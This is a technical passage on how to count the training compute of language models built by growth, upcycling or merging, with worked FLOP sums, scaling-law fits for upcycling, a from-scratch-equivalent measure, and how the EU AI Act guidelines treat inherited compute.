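This saved 44.7% of the compute for BERT-Base, but only 22.5% for GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters and started from a model with 117 million. These figures include the 3.6e15 FLOP used for the 100 mapping steps, which is negligible. With 10,000 steps the mapping was slightly better, but the saving for BERT-Base fell to 38.9% because the mapping took 3.6e17 FLOP.

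### Why an unchanged function can still learn slowly

Like upcycled experts, exact copies of a unit may never become different from each other. In the widened example, h2 and h3 have the same weights, so every training step changes both by the same amount and the extra unit adds nothing.

Adding a little noise to the copied weights breaks the symmetry between the copies, as does dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Du and colleagues mixed 20% random values into the new neurons of a widened model. After 40 billion tokens, this model scored 0.41 points higher on average than one with exact copies. The next-layer weights in bert2BERT probably help because they also break the symmetry.

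The optimizer can also slow down learning. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next adjustment. Newly added weights have no such history, and copying the old averages can be wrong. In the example, reducing the outgoing weight from 4 to 2 halves the gradient on the incoming weights of h2 and h3, so their average gradient should also be halved and their average squared gradient divided by four. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) builds on earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who argued that growth should transform the full training state, not just the weights. Otherwise a model that starts with almost the right loss can still learn badly.

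The learning-rate schedule is part of that state. A finished model has usually reached a low learning rate. Suddenly returning to a high rate can damage what the model has learned, but staying at a low one may leave the new parts undertrained. For Net2Net, the best starting rate was about a tenth of the small network's initial rate. Developers who grow a language model partway through training reduce the rate much less. FLM-101B, a language model discussed below, started its three stages at 4e-4, 3.4e-4 and 2e-4.

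It also matters when the developer grows the model. In the tests by Du and colleagues, stacking untrained layers was no better than ordinary training from scratch, but even 1 billion tokens of prior training gave a clear speed-up. Training the small model for too long wasted compute that the large model could have used. They fitted the best number of tokens d for the small model as

log10(d) = 0.88 × log10(N) + 163.27 / log10(C) − 5.74,

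where N is the large model's parameter count and C the total budget in FLOP. For 7 billion parameters and 1.26e22 FLOP, the formula gives about 20 billion tokens. A small model of a quarter the size would use them up for less than 2% of the budget. This is an extrapolation, because the fit rests on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

In the same tests, the best growth factor was between 2 and 4. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, found that doubling was the most reliable choice and that there is an upper limit beyond which training from scratch is more efficient. They agree that a grown model can finish well even if it doesn't match its parent's performance at the start. The gains were largest below 20 training tokens per parameter and shrank with longer training. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that the speed-up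 for a 410-million-parameter model fell from 53.1% at 400 billion tokens to 31.0% at 700 billion, though they extrapolate that some advantage would remain after 8 trillion tokens.

### Adding up the stages

If a dense model grows during training, the 6ND formula applies to each stage separately:

C = 6 × N1 × D1 + 6 × N2 × D2 + … + 6 × Nk × Dk,

where Ni is the number of parameters at stage i and Di the number of tokens processed at that stage.

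FLM-101B is a good test of the formula because its developers published both numbers for every stage. In *FLM-101B*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters for $100,000. They trained it on English and Chinese text in three stages, using function-preserving growth.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 245.37 billion | 2.36e22 |
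| 51 billion | 39.64 billion | 1.21e22 |
| 101 billion | 26.54 billion | 1.61e22 |
| **All stages** | **311.55 billion** | **5.18e22** |

Li and colleagues report 5.28e22 FLOP, about 2% more. Multiplying the final size by all the tokens would give

6 × 101e9 × 311.55e9 = 1.89e23 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times too high. The first 245 billion tokens never passed through 101 billion parameters, so each cost only 6 × 16e9 operations. The staged sum is always the smaller of the two when a model only gets larger. If the size rose steadily from almost nothing to N, the average size would be N/2 and the sum would be half as large. FLM-101B saved more than half because it stayed small for most of its tokens.

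The choice of formula determines whether this model falls above or below the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold. The staged sum is about half the threshold, while the incorrect formula gives almost double the threshold. Counting only the final stage would give 1.61e22 FLOP and leave out more than two thirds of the operations.

Li and colleagues report that growth reduced training time by 72%, from 76.74 days to 21.54. The 21.54 days cover all three stages. The 76.74 days are an estimate for training a 101-billion-parameter model at full size throughout on the same number of tokens, which the team could not afford to do. The comparison therefore shows that the tokens took less time to process, but not that the grown model was as good as the full-size one would have been.

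FLM-101B averaged 43.9 on four English tests, while Llama 7B, a smaller model from Meta trained with a similar amount of compute (4.95e22 FLOP), averaged 49.7. FLM-101B was at a disadvantage on these tests because almost half of its training text was Chinese.

One team planned FLM-101B's growth as a single project. It trained the small models in order to produce the large one, and chose the data, the schedule and when to grow the model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar plan. The developers trained a 14-layer version of the model on tens of billions of tokens and stacked it to 28 layers. They kept the learning-rate schedule and the count of samples already used, so training continued as one run.

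A developer can also start from a finished model that somebody trained for another purpose. Suppose a team doubles the layers of B, the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and trains the resulting 14-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The new compute is

6 × 14e9 × 1e12 = 8.4e22 FLOP,

exactly as much as B's pre-training. The cumulative compute is 1.68e23 FLOP. The team may reasonably say that it spent only half of this, since B would have existed anyway. That is a statement about the team's budget, and the finished model still depends on both halves. If the same team had trained B as the first stage of its own project, the weights and the staged sum would be identical, but nobody would think of leaving out the first half.

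Outsiders can rarely check the sum, because the staged formula needs more than a final parameter count and a total number of tokens. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the developers' account of growing a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, notes that reports on leading models mention growth only in passing and leave out the recipe.

### Growing mixture-of-experts checkpoints

Growth can also start from a mixture-of-experts model. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted to reuse well-trained checkpoints that developers would otherwise discard. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, they tested growing models by adding layers and by adding experts.

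For depth, they compared stacking with interposition, which repeats each layer in place, so that 1-2-3 becomes 1-1-2-2-3-3. Interposition worked better on well-trained models. In such models, average weight size tends to increase from early layers to late ones, and stacking interrupts this pattern by putting an early layer after a late one. In a 20-layer model with 3 billion parameters, the drop at the join was about ten times the average difference between neighbouring layers.

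The two methods began to diverge when the small model had used about as much compute as the Chinchilla scaling law recommends, roughly 20 tokens per active parameter. This helps explain why stacking did so well for Du and colleagues. In their 7-billion-parameter experiment, the small model had about 1.75 billion parameters and was trained on only 10 billion tokens, less than a third of the recommended number.

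To widen the model, Wang, Ding and colleagues doubled both the total number of experts and the number active for each token, which worked better than doubling only the total. They copied the router's weights along with the experts, so a token that used to go to one expert now goes to both copies, and the output hardly changes. Adding noise equal to 1% of the weights' normal spread raised accuracy by about one point, but much larger amounts did harm. Upcycled dense models have needed far more noise, probably because their routers start out random. Adding layers generally gave better results than adding experts, and the order did not matter when the team did both.

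They then grew a model with 17 billion parameters in two steps. The staged formula gives these totals, with N counting only active parameters:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | 2.17 billion | 600 billion | 7.8e21 |
| 35 billion | 3.52 billion | 300 billion | 6.3e21 |
| 70 billion | 5.64 billion | 100 billion | 3.4e21 |
| **All stages** | | **1 trillion** | **1.75e22** |

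Multiplying the final active size by all the tokens would give 3.4e22 FLOP, nearly twice the staged sum. The last stage accounts for less than a fifth of that sum.

The final model averaged 64.17 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, 6.18 points more than a model trained from scratch, which is the 10.6% improvement given in the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, both models had "identical extra compute budgets", but those budgets exclude the training of the 17-billion-parameter model. The two later stages took about 9.7e21 FLOP, so the grown model's cumulative compute was roughly 1.8 times that of the model trained from scratch.

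Smaller tests show how much the excluded training matters. The team saved checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model at different points in training, doubled the number of layers in each, and trained each grown model with another 3e20 FLOP. A model of the larger size trained from scratch with 3e20 FLOP reached 38.8% accuracy, while the model grown from the step-88,000 checkpoint reached 49.0%. Training up to that checkpoint had already taken about 1.6e21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, five times as much as the additional training. The grown model scored 46.4% immediately after its layers were doubled, so it had most of its lead before the additional training began.

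When the team instead fixed the total budget, including the small model's training, growth did about as well as training from scratch or slightly better. Early checkpoints gave the best results because they left more of the budget for the larger model. Growth did worse only when it started very late. The team recommends growing from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays, and spending at least the same order of magnitude of compute after growth as before it. The title of *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) suggests a related limit on the value of long prior training.

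### Which savings include the small model

For the 7-billion-parameter model trained by Du and colleagues, counting the small model's training compute hardly changes the saving. Training from scratch on 300 billion tokens takes 1.26e22 FLOP. The grown model reached the same loss after the equivalent of 194 billion tokens. Du and colleagues report this as a 54.6% speed-up, because 300 is 54.6% more than 194, but the reduction in compute is 35%.

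The 194 billion include the small model. It had a quarter of the large model's size and trained on 10 billion tokens, which took as much compute as 2.5 billion tokens at full size. The two ways of counting are therefore:

- With the small model: 8.15e21 FLOP, a saving of 35.3%.
- Without it: 8.04e21 FLOP, a saving of 36.2%.

The difference is small only because the small model stopped training early. If it had been a finished model trained on 300 billion tokens, its training would have taken 3.15e21 FLOP. With the same head start, the saving would be 36% without counting the small model's training compute and 11% after counting it.

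Counting the small model's training could also erase the saving reported for bert2BERT. Chen, Yin and colleagues list 4.0e19 FLOP for the large model, compared with 7.3e19 from scratch, and do not list the small model's training separately. The small model has about half as many parameters as the large one, so it would have taken roughly 3.6e19 FLOP if it trained on as many tokens as the from-scratch BERT-Base. The total would then be 7.6e19 FLOP, slightly more than training from scratch.

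| Method | Reported result | Does it count the small model's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Net2Net | about 40% fewer batches | no |
| bert2BERT | 45% less compute | apparently not |
| LiGO | 44.7% less compute for BERT-Base | apparently not, but it counts the mapping steps |
| HyperCloning | training 2 to 4 times faster | apparently not |
| Stacking, 7 billion parameters | 54.6% speed-up, or 35% less compute | yes |
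| FLM-101B | 72% less time | yes, but the baseline is an estimate |
| SOLAR | higher scores than Llama 2 and Mistral 7B | not a comparison of compute |
| Growth from 17 to 70 billion parameters | 10.6% higher accuracy | no |

If growing a small model into a large one makes the large model's training s times faster, it saves a fraction 1 − 1/s of the compute needed to train the large model from scratch. A developer who gets the small model without training it keeps the full saving, but one who trains it just for this purpose has to subtract the compute used to train it. At HyperCloning's lower reported speed-up of 2, the saving disappears once training the small model has taken half the from-scratch compute. At a speed-up of 4, it disappears at three quarters.

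## How much training from scratch the inherited weights replace

Two parent models trained with the same compute can save their descendants very different amounts of training. A count of inherited FLOP does not show this difference because it measures only the compute used to train the parents. The from-scratch equivalent is the compute needed to train a model from random weights to the derived model's performance, so it measures the benefit of the inherited weights in the same unit.

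### Reading the value off a curve

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the derived model's loss on held-out text.
2. Train models of the same architecture from random weights with increasing amounts of compute, and find the amount at which they reach that loss. This is the from-scratch equivalent.
3. Subtract the new compute. The remainder is the training that the inherited weights replaced.
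4. Divide the remainder by the inherited compute.

As a formula,

replacement share = (from-scratch equivalent − new compute) / inherited compute.

The numbers in this example are invented. A team upcycles B, the 7-billion-parameter model that took 8.4e22 FLOP to pre-train, into a mixture of experts. The new model reaches a loss of 2.15 after 4.2e22 FLOP of further training. The same architecture trained from random weights needs 1.05e23 FLOP to reach that loss. The inherited weights therefore replaced 1.05e23 − 4.2e22 = 6.3e22 FLOP of training from scratch, which is 75% of the compute used to pre-train B.

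If the share is 1, the cumulative compute equals the from-scratch equivalent. Wang, Ding and colleagues' results suggest a share close to 1, because their grown models did about as well as models trained from scratch on the same total budget. A share of 0 means that the from-scratch model catches up after the same amount of new training, as it did at the crossing points Komatsuzaki and Muennighoff reported for upcycling. If the share is below 0, the developer would have done better to start with random weights.

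The share can also be far above 1, because it is the ratio of new training saved to old training inherited. In the 7-billion-parameter stacking experiment by Du and colleagues, the small model took only 1.05e20 FLOP to train, but starting from it saved about 4.6e21 FLOP of later training, so each inherited FLOP replaced about 43. The small model had seen only 10 billion tokens, so much of the gain probably came from faster learning after stacking rather than from knowledge it already had.

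### The scaling law for upcycling

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured how this exchange rate changes as training goes on. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different points, and trained mixtures of experts from scratch for comparison. For a fixed architecture, the loss of the upcycled model follows

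L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E.

D1 is the number of tokens used to train the dense parent, and D2 is the number used after upcycling. E is the part of the loss that more data cannot remove, and log is the natural logarithm. A and the alphas are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

D1 appears twice, with opposite effects. In the first factor, a larger D1 lowers the loss, because the upcycled model starts out as good as its parent. In the exponent of D2, the interaction term α3 log D1 makes each further token less useful. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, Liew and colleagues suspect that this happens because experts copied from a long-trained parent have little room to specialise. For models with eight experts, two of them active, leaving out the interaction term raised the error of the fit from 0.0031 to 0.0095.

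They then added model size and fitted two laws for this architecture, where N is the number of parameters in the dense parent, not counting embeddings:

Upcycled: L = 16.3 × D1^(−0.043) × D2^(−0.085 + 0.000798 log D1) + 8.53 × N^(−0.112) + 0.165

From scratch: L = 32.0 × D^(−0.161) + 7.05 × N^(−0.080) + 0.165

With a parent trained on 20 billion tokens, the exponent of D2 is −0.066, so each doubling of the new tokens removes 4.5% of the data-dependent part of the upcycled model's loss. The reduction is 10.6% for the from-scratch model, which starts with a much higher loss.

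To find where it catches up, Liew and colleagues set D1, D2 and D to the same value D* and looked for equal losses. The solution is approximately

D* = 4 × (N / 10^9)^(−0.7 + 0.04 log(N / 10^9)) billion tokens.

This gives 4 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter parent and, by extrapolation, about 1.2 billion for a parent of B's size. They conclude that training from scratch is more efficient above D*.

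Real parents have usually been trained on many more tokens than D*. The two laws also cover unequal token counts, and the table applies them to a 1-billion-parameter parent. The mixture of experts has 1.75 billion active parameters, so each new token takes 1.75 times as much compute as a token of dense training.

| Parent's tokens | New tokens | From-scratch tokens for the same loss | Replacement share |
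|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 5 billion | 6.7 billion | 15% |
| 20 billion | 20 billion | 17 billion | −25% |
| 20 billion | 70 billion | 42 billion | −243% |
| 70 billion | 5 billion | 9.2 billion | 10% |
| 70 billion | 20 billion | 24 billion | 9% |
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 59 billion | −29% |

In the fourth row, for example, the old weights replace 4.2 billion tokens of mixture-of-experts training, or 4.4e19 FLOP. That is 10% of the 4.2e20 FLOP it took to train the parent.

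A model that inherits weights from a longer-trained parent keeps its advantage for longer, but not in proportion to the parent's training. By these formulas, a model trained from scratch catches up after about 12 billion new tokens if the parent was trained on 20 billion, and after about 36 billion if the parent was trained on 70 billion. The catch-up point falls from 60% of the parent's tokens to about half, which helps explain why earlier studies reported different percentages.

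These shares are much less certain than the formulas make them look, because loss curves are so flat that a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. When Liew and colleagues tested the upcycling law on data they had left out of the fit, its typical error was 0.015. If the upcycled model's loss were off by that much, the 9% in the fifth row could be anywhere from 2% to 18%.

The laws also conflict with the OLMoE comparison. For a 1-billion-parameter parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, the published coefficients predict that the from-scratch model never catches up. In OLMoE, with a similar parent, it caught up after 500 billion tokens. The predicted gap narrows to less than 0.02, so a small error in the fit, or the rounding of the coefficients, could explain the wrong prediction. The parent also had about 27 times as much training as any model used to fit the law.

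Liew and colleagues also used the law to compare ways of using a fixed compute budget when no dense parent exists yet. Training one model from scratch beat every split between dense training and upcycling. In their setting, then, each FLOP used to train a parent specially for upcycling replaces less than one FLOP of training from scratch.

### Growth and continued pre-training

Liew and Kato extended the work in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (first titled *From Acceleration to Saturation*). In more than 450 runs, they either enlarged models by stacking or widening, or kept the size fixed and continued pre-training on code or mathematics. The same formula fitted all these methods, with D2 now standing for the tokens used after the growth or change of data. The slowdown was stronger for growth than for continued pre-training.

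They also tested the assumption behind a plain sum of training, that old and new tokens are interchangeable and the loss depends only on D1 + D2. This sum measures how much training took place, but it predicted the loss poorly. For a 100-million-parameter model doubled by stacking, the error was 0.025, compared with 0.0028 for the formula with the interaction term. For continued training on code, the errors were 0.021 and 0.0016.

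From-scratch training overtakes growth much later than it overtakes upcycling. For doubling by stacking, Liew and Kato put the threshold, D*, at 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter parent, and their approximation gives about 48 trillion for a parent of B's size. The upcycling law gives 1.2 billion tokens for the same parent, about 40,000 times fewer. One likely reason is that a mixture of experts trained from scratch improves faster with data than a dense model (the fitted exponents are 0.161 and 0.092). But both thresholds are extrapolated from parents of at most 1 billion parameters, and such a large difference is a good reason to trust neither at 7 billion.

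The published coefficients are also rounded too coarsely for outsiders to calculate a replacement share for growth. Liew and Kato give α3 as 0.003, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0035. If B is doubled in depth and trained on another trillion tokens, and the other coefficients are held fixed, the from-scratch equivalent could be anywhere from 13 billion tokens to more than 10^16.

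The experiments support the first part of the law better than its long-run prediction. Liew and Kato doubled 0.5-billion-parameter models that had trained on different amounts of text. The model whose parent had seen 74 billion tokens led the one whose parent had seen 9 billion by 0.0083 in loss after 148 billion new tokens, and by 0.0043 after 258 billion. The benefit of eight times as much prior training was small and still shrinking. The law predicts that the longer-trained parent will eventually give the worse model, but this had not happened after 258 billion tokens. In a longer test with tiny models, random variation between runs was too large to show whether it would.

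The cause of the slowdown is also uncertain. Parents trained for longer produced larger gradients in the second stage, which may mean their weights are in a steep region where further training is difficult. Liew and Kato found no clear trend in the size of the weights or in how much the training curves fluctuated.

### A test that adds the parent's compute

In their 2026 experiments, Mallik and colleagues tested the same idea as Liew and Kato, that growth helps only within limits. They did not refit the Liew and Kato law, because they assume that a developer who downloads a checkpoint does not know how long it was trained. Their method multiplies the small model's weights by 0.4, puts zeros in the new positions and then adds random noise everywhere. Shrinking the old weights gives the new neurons more influence over what the network learns next.

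For a model with 287 million parameters, starting from a smaller model was estimated to beat training from scratch only up to a certain growth factor. At a budget of 1.65e18 FLOP, that limit was 12.4 when the parent's training compute was left out and 8.3 when it was counted. At 4.01e18 FLOP, the limits were 7.1 and 4.4. At the two largest budgets, counting the parent's compute lowered the limit to 1, so no growth factor beat training from scratch.

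These results bound the replacement share. The share is above 1 where growth beats training from scratch even with the parent's compute counted, because each inherited FLOP then replaces more than one FLOP of training from scratch. It is between 0 and 1 where growth wins only if the parent's compute is excluded. The same method moved from the first case to the second as the budget grew, consistent with the saturation Liew and Kato describe. The bounds are approximate because they come from curves fitted to only a few growth factors.

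### Effective data and equivalent compute

Researchers had measured the value of earlier training before anyone fitted these laws. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed it in data. They pre-trained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and asked how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed from scratch to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred:

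D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off the measured curves, so the formula is within roughly a factor of two in this case. The ratio shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows, falling by a factor of 6.6 with ten times as much Python.

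The formula holds only when data is scarce. With plenty of Python data, small pre-trained models did worse than models trained on Python from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the pre-trained weights no longer seemed to adapt well, and noted that better tuning might have fixed it. Ossification resembles the negative shares in the upcycling table, although Liew and colleagues found a gradual slowdown that begins much earlier.

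Effective data is hard to convert into compute. Hernandez and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, which on a small dataset means repeating the same text many times. They also left the pre-training compute out of their main comparisons, so their measure shows how much data the old weights replaced, but not whether producing those weights was an efficient way to replace it.

Barnett's *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) works from a different law,

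L = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E,

where p stands for pre-training tokens and f for fine-tuning data. G is a gap that no amount of pre-training can close. Setting this loss equal to that of a model without pre-training gives a multiplier for the fine-tuning data:

[(G + A) / (G + A × p^(−α))]^(1/β).

This multiplier does not depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, and it cannot exceed [(G + A) / G]^(1/β), however long the pre-training lasts. Liew and Kato also tried this form, but it fitted their runs on code less well than the law with the interaction term, with an error of 0.0022 compared with 0.0016.

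*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique does. A technique that makes a model as good as one trained with five times the compute has a gain of 5. The paper surveys published results on tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating training data. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

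Model merging is not one of Davidson and colleagues' five categories, but their measure is easy to apply to it. Suppose a merge of B's fine-tunes performs like a version of B trained with 1.2 times the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 1.2, and its from-scratch equivalent is 1.2 × 8.4e22 = 1.0e23 FLOP. The gain measures only what merging added, so the replacement share is needed to measure what the parents supplied. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so their factors depend on how well other people's benchmark results reveal the effect of compute.

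### OpenAI Five and its rerun

OpenAI Five is one large system for which a from-scratch run exists. It learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and it beat the world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes its training. Over ten months, the game changed and the team wanted a larger network with different inputs. Instead of starting again each time, the team altered the network about twenty times and carried over the trained weights, a process it called surgery.

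The team then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final architecture and version of the game. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute (6.7e22 FLOP, at 8.64e19 FLOP per petaflop/s-day), and Rerun used about 150 (1.3e22 FLOP). Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

The from-scratch equivalent of OpenAI Five is therefore less than 1.3e22 FLOP, at most a fifth of its cumulative compute. Most of that compute was not needed to reach its level of play. Some of it trained the model for older versions of the game, and some trained it with settings that the team later improved.

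Rerun needed relatively little compute partly because its developers had learned during the first run which network, settings and training procedure to use. Berner and colleagues estimate that without surgery, training from scratch after every major change would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they would probably have made fewer changes. A from-scratch run with today's best recipe measures how much training the finished model needed, but leaves out the compute used to find the recipe.

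### The result depends on the test and the recipe

Loss usually falls steadily during training, but benchmark scores are less regular. *EvoLM* (2025) reports pre-training runs of 10 to 320 billion tokens on models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. More pre-training improved results on general tasks, but the gains became small beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. On some specialised tasks, more pre-training led to worse results after post-training. When benchmark scores are plotted against training compute, a given score may therefore correspond to two different amounts of compute, or to none.

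The size of the head start also depends on the benchmark. Mallik and colleagues compared a grown 1.2-billion-parameter model with one trained from scratch. The grown model scored 4.4 points higher on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only 0.4 points higher on MMLU. Both models scored about 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the test could not have shown a difference at this scale. Each score came from a single model, and Mallik and colleagues treat the comparison as a rough check.

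Merges are especially hard to place on a loss curve. A merge might combine mathematical skill with fluent Japanese and still predict ordinary web text no better than its base model. Merging would then appear to replace no additional training if judged by loss, but might appear to replace a lot if judged by a mathematics test in Japanese. This has not been established. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured both loss and benchmark scores for their merges, but compared them with fine-tuned models rather than from-scratch runs. The Chimera merge of DeepSeek's models is hard to place for another reason: its main advantage was shorter answers, which neither loss nor accuracy measures.

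The from-scratch equivalent depends as much on the training recipe as on the test. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which it believes was built on GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have helped. o1's equivalent is therefore enormous or undefined if the from-scratch recipe contains only pre-training, but it may be close to the compute OpenAI actually used if the recipe also includes reasoning training.

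Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs, can make the from-scratch equivalent misleadingly small. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with only 3% of BERT's training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT learned to imitate. In the same way, if the reference model learns from the outputs of the derived model's parents, it benefits from the inherited training without that training being counted. A fair recipe for the reference model therefore has to exclude the parents' outputs as well as their weights.

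### Use by a regulator before release

A regulator could easily measure a finished model's loss, since running 100 million tokens of test text through a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4e18 FLOP, less than 0.002% of B's pre-training compute. Producing the curve to compare it with is harder, because loss values are comparable only on the same text, tokenized the same way, and each architecture needs its own set of from-scratch runs. For a model near the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, somebody would have to either train a reference model with about that much compute or extrapolate from much smaller ones. The upcycling law shows how uncertain an extrapolated answer can be, even for models with 1 billion parameters.

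The from-scratch equivalent also comes too late to serve as a first filter, because it can be determined only once the derived model exists. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, but the from-scratch equivalent could inform only a decision about release, not a notification before training. Once the model exists, a regulator could test it directly for the abilities that cause concern, without first converting its performance into FLOP.

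The measure is more useful for setting rules than for applying them to individual models. A research institute could run controlled comparisons for each construction method and publish the range of replacement shares. Regulators could then see whether counting all inherited compute typically overstates or understates what a method passes on. No single number fits all methods, because the shares in existing results range from below zero for long upcycling runs to 43 for a model that developers stacked early and trained briefly.

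## How laws and published guidance count inherited compute

Current compute thresholds apply to the sum of operations performed, not to the compute needed to train an equivalent model from scratch. Anyone who applies them to a merged, upcycled or grown model therefore needs a rule for counting the operations used to train its parent models. Lawmakers and researchers have used or proposed four such rules, and some texts don't specify which to use.

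### Four ways to add up the parents

Let T1 to Tk be the total training compute of a model's k parents, each total including the compute used to train that parent's ancestors, and let n be the new compute. Suppose all the parents descend from one ancestor, which took S compute to train.

| Rule | Cumulative compute | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Add every parent in full | T1 + … + Tk + n | each parent's total |
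| Add all runs, but count shared ancestors once | T1 + … + Tk − (k − 1) × S + n | each parent's total and its ancestry |
| Take the largest parent plus later training | the largest T + n | the largest parent's total |
| Count new compute only | n | nothing about the parents |

Each row gives a result no larger than the row above it. With a single parent, the first three rules all give T1 + n. This covers upcycling from one dense checkpoint and most model growth, so for those methods the only dispute is whether inherited compute counts at all. With several parents, the first two rules still agree if the parents are unrelated, because S is zero. The second and third agree if the parents are checkpoints from one run, because the last checkpoint already includes all the earlier training.

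Developers can lower their count under some of these rules without making a weaker model. They can do this under the third rule by splitting the training among several parents of equal size, and under the fourth by starting from any finished model, including one of their own. The first rule makes the count too high by including shared training more than once.

### Cumulative compute in the EU

Article 51 of the AI Act bases its systemic-risk threshold on "the cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this covers activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Neither passage mentions merging.

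In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. If a developer merges or averages weights, or uses existing weights to initialise a model, the cumulative total should include the compute that trained those weights. This covers soups, upcycled models and grown models, and it rules out counting only new compute. It also rules out counting only the largest parent's compute, because the Commission makes no exception for smaller parents.

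The Commission does not say whether a shared ancestor's compute counts once or once per parent. Counting it once fits the Act better, because Article 51 refers to computation "used" for training and the base model was pre-trained only once. If it counted once per parent, even the merge of 128 fine-tunes of B would be presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer who doesn't know how the parents are related might still add their compute in full as a precaution. A provider who notifies the Commission has to give the compute to two significant figures and describe how it was estimated, including any approximations, so the notification can state which counting rule the provider used.

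The annex also has no method for counting part of a parent's training, although some models inherit only some of a parent's weights. The DeepSeek Chimera took its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, and Drop-Upcycling keeps only half of the neurons in each expert. A developer who copies a few layers would apparently inherit the same total as one who copies them all. Counting compute in proportion to the share of weights copied would be easy but hard to justify, since each layer learned its values in a run that trained all the layers together.

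### One annex, two definitions

The treatment of inherited weights is less clear at the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The Commission uses the cumulative amount for models with systemic risk and to decide whether a model belongs in that class. For every other model, training compute means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The passage on merging refers only to the cumulative amount.

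It makes more sense to treat the parents' training as having updated the parameters now in the model, and so to count inherited compute towards the 10^23 FLOP threshold. This puts Marco-Mini, which Alibaba upcycled from Qwen3-0.6B, above the threshold. A strict reader could exclude inherited compute, which would put Marco-Mini well below it. But a plain merge would then have zero training compute, however much training its parents had received, because its weights are not trained after the merge.

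Even on this reading, the two definitions differ on compute that supports training without updating any weights. For example, the Commission's general rule includes the scoring passes of an evolutionary search in the cumulative amount, but it is doubtful whether those passes contribute "directly" to parameter updates.

The difference can be large for synthetic data. Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter student model on 2 trillion tokens of text, all written by a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher itself was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The relevant amounts are:

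- Training the student takes 8.4e22 FLOP, which counts under both definitions.
- Writing the text takes 2 × 70e9 × 2e12 = 2.8e23 FLOP. This counts towards the cumulative amount unless the text is publicly accessible.
- Training the teacher took 6.3e24 FLOP. This does not count, because the Commission excludes the training of parent models used in distillation.

The student's cumulative total is 3.6e23 FLOP, but only the 8.4e22 FLOP of direct training counts toward the 10^23 threshold, so the student falls just below it.

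If the developer had also initialised the student with some of the teacher's layers, the teacher's training would count too, and the cumulative total would be 6.7e24 FLOP, about 18 times as much. Copying a few layers hardly changes the developer's work and might not improve the student much. The objection to this sharp boundary is that a student can learn as much from a teacher's outputs as from its weights. One practical reply is that weights come from an identifiable file, while generated text mixes with other text and can pass through many people before it reaches a model. The Commission gives a similar reason for leaving out publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public data, but it gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training.

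Under the exclusion for public data, a company that publishes the 2 trillion tokens may leave out the 2.8e23 FLOP it spent generating them, even though publishing them does not change its student model.

### Rejected candidates and failed experiments

The Commission also excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. It does not count compute that improves a model only through what people learn, as in exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, or failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer throws away.

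Under this rule, the lessons OpenAI's team learned from training OpenAI Five would add nothing to the compute of Rerun, the second Dota 2 agent. OpenAI Five's own total would include all of its training, because the team carried its weights through every redesign.

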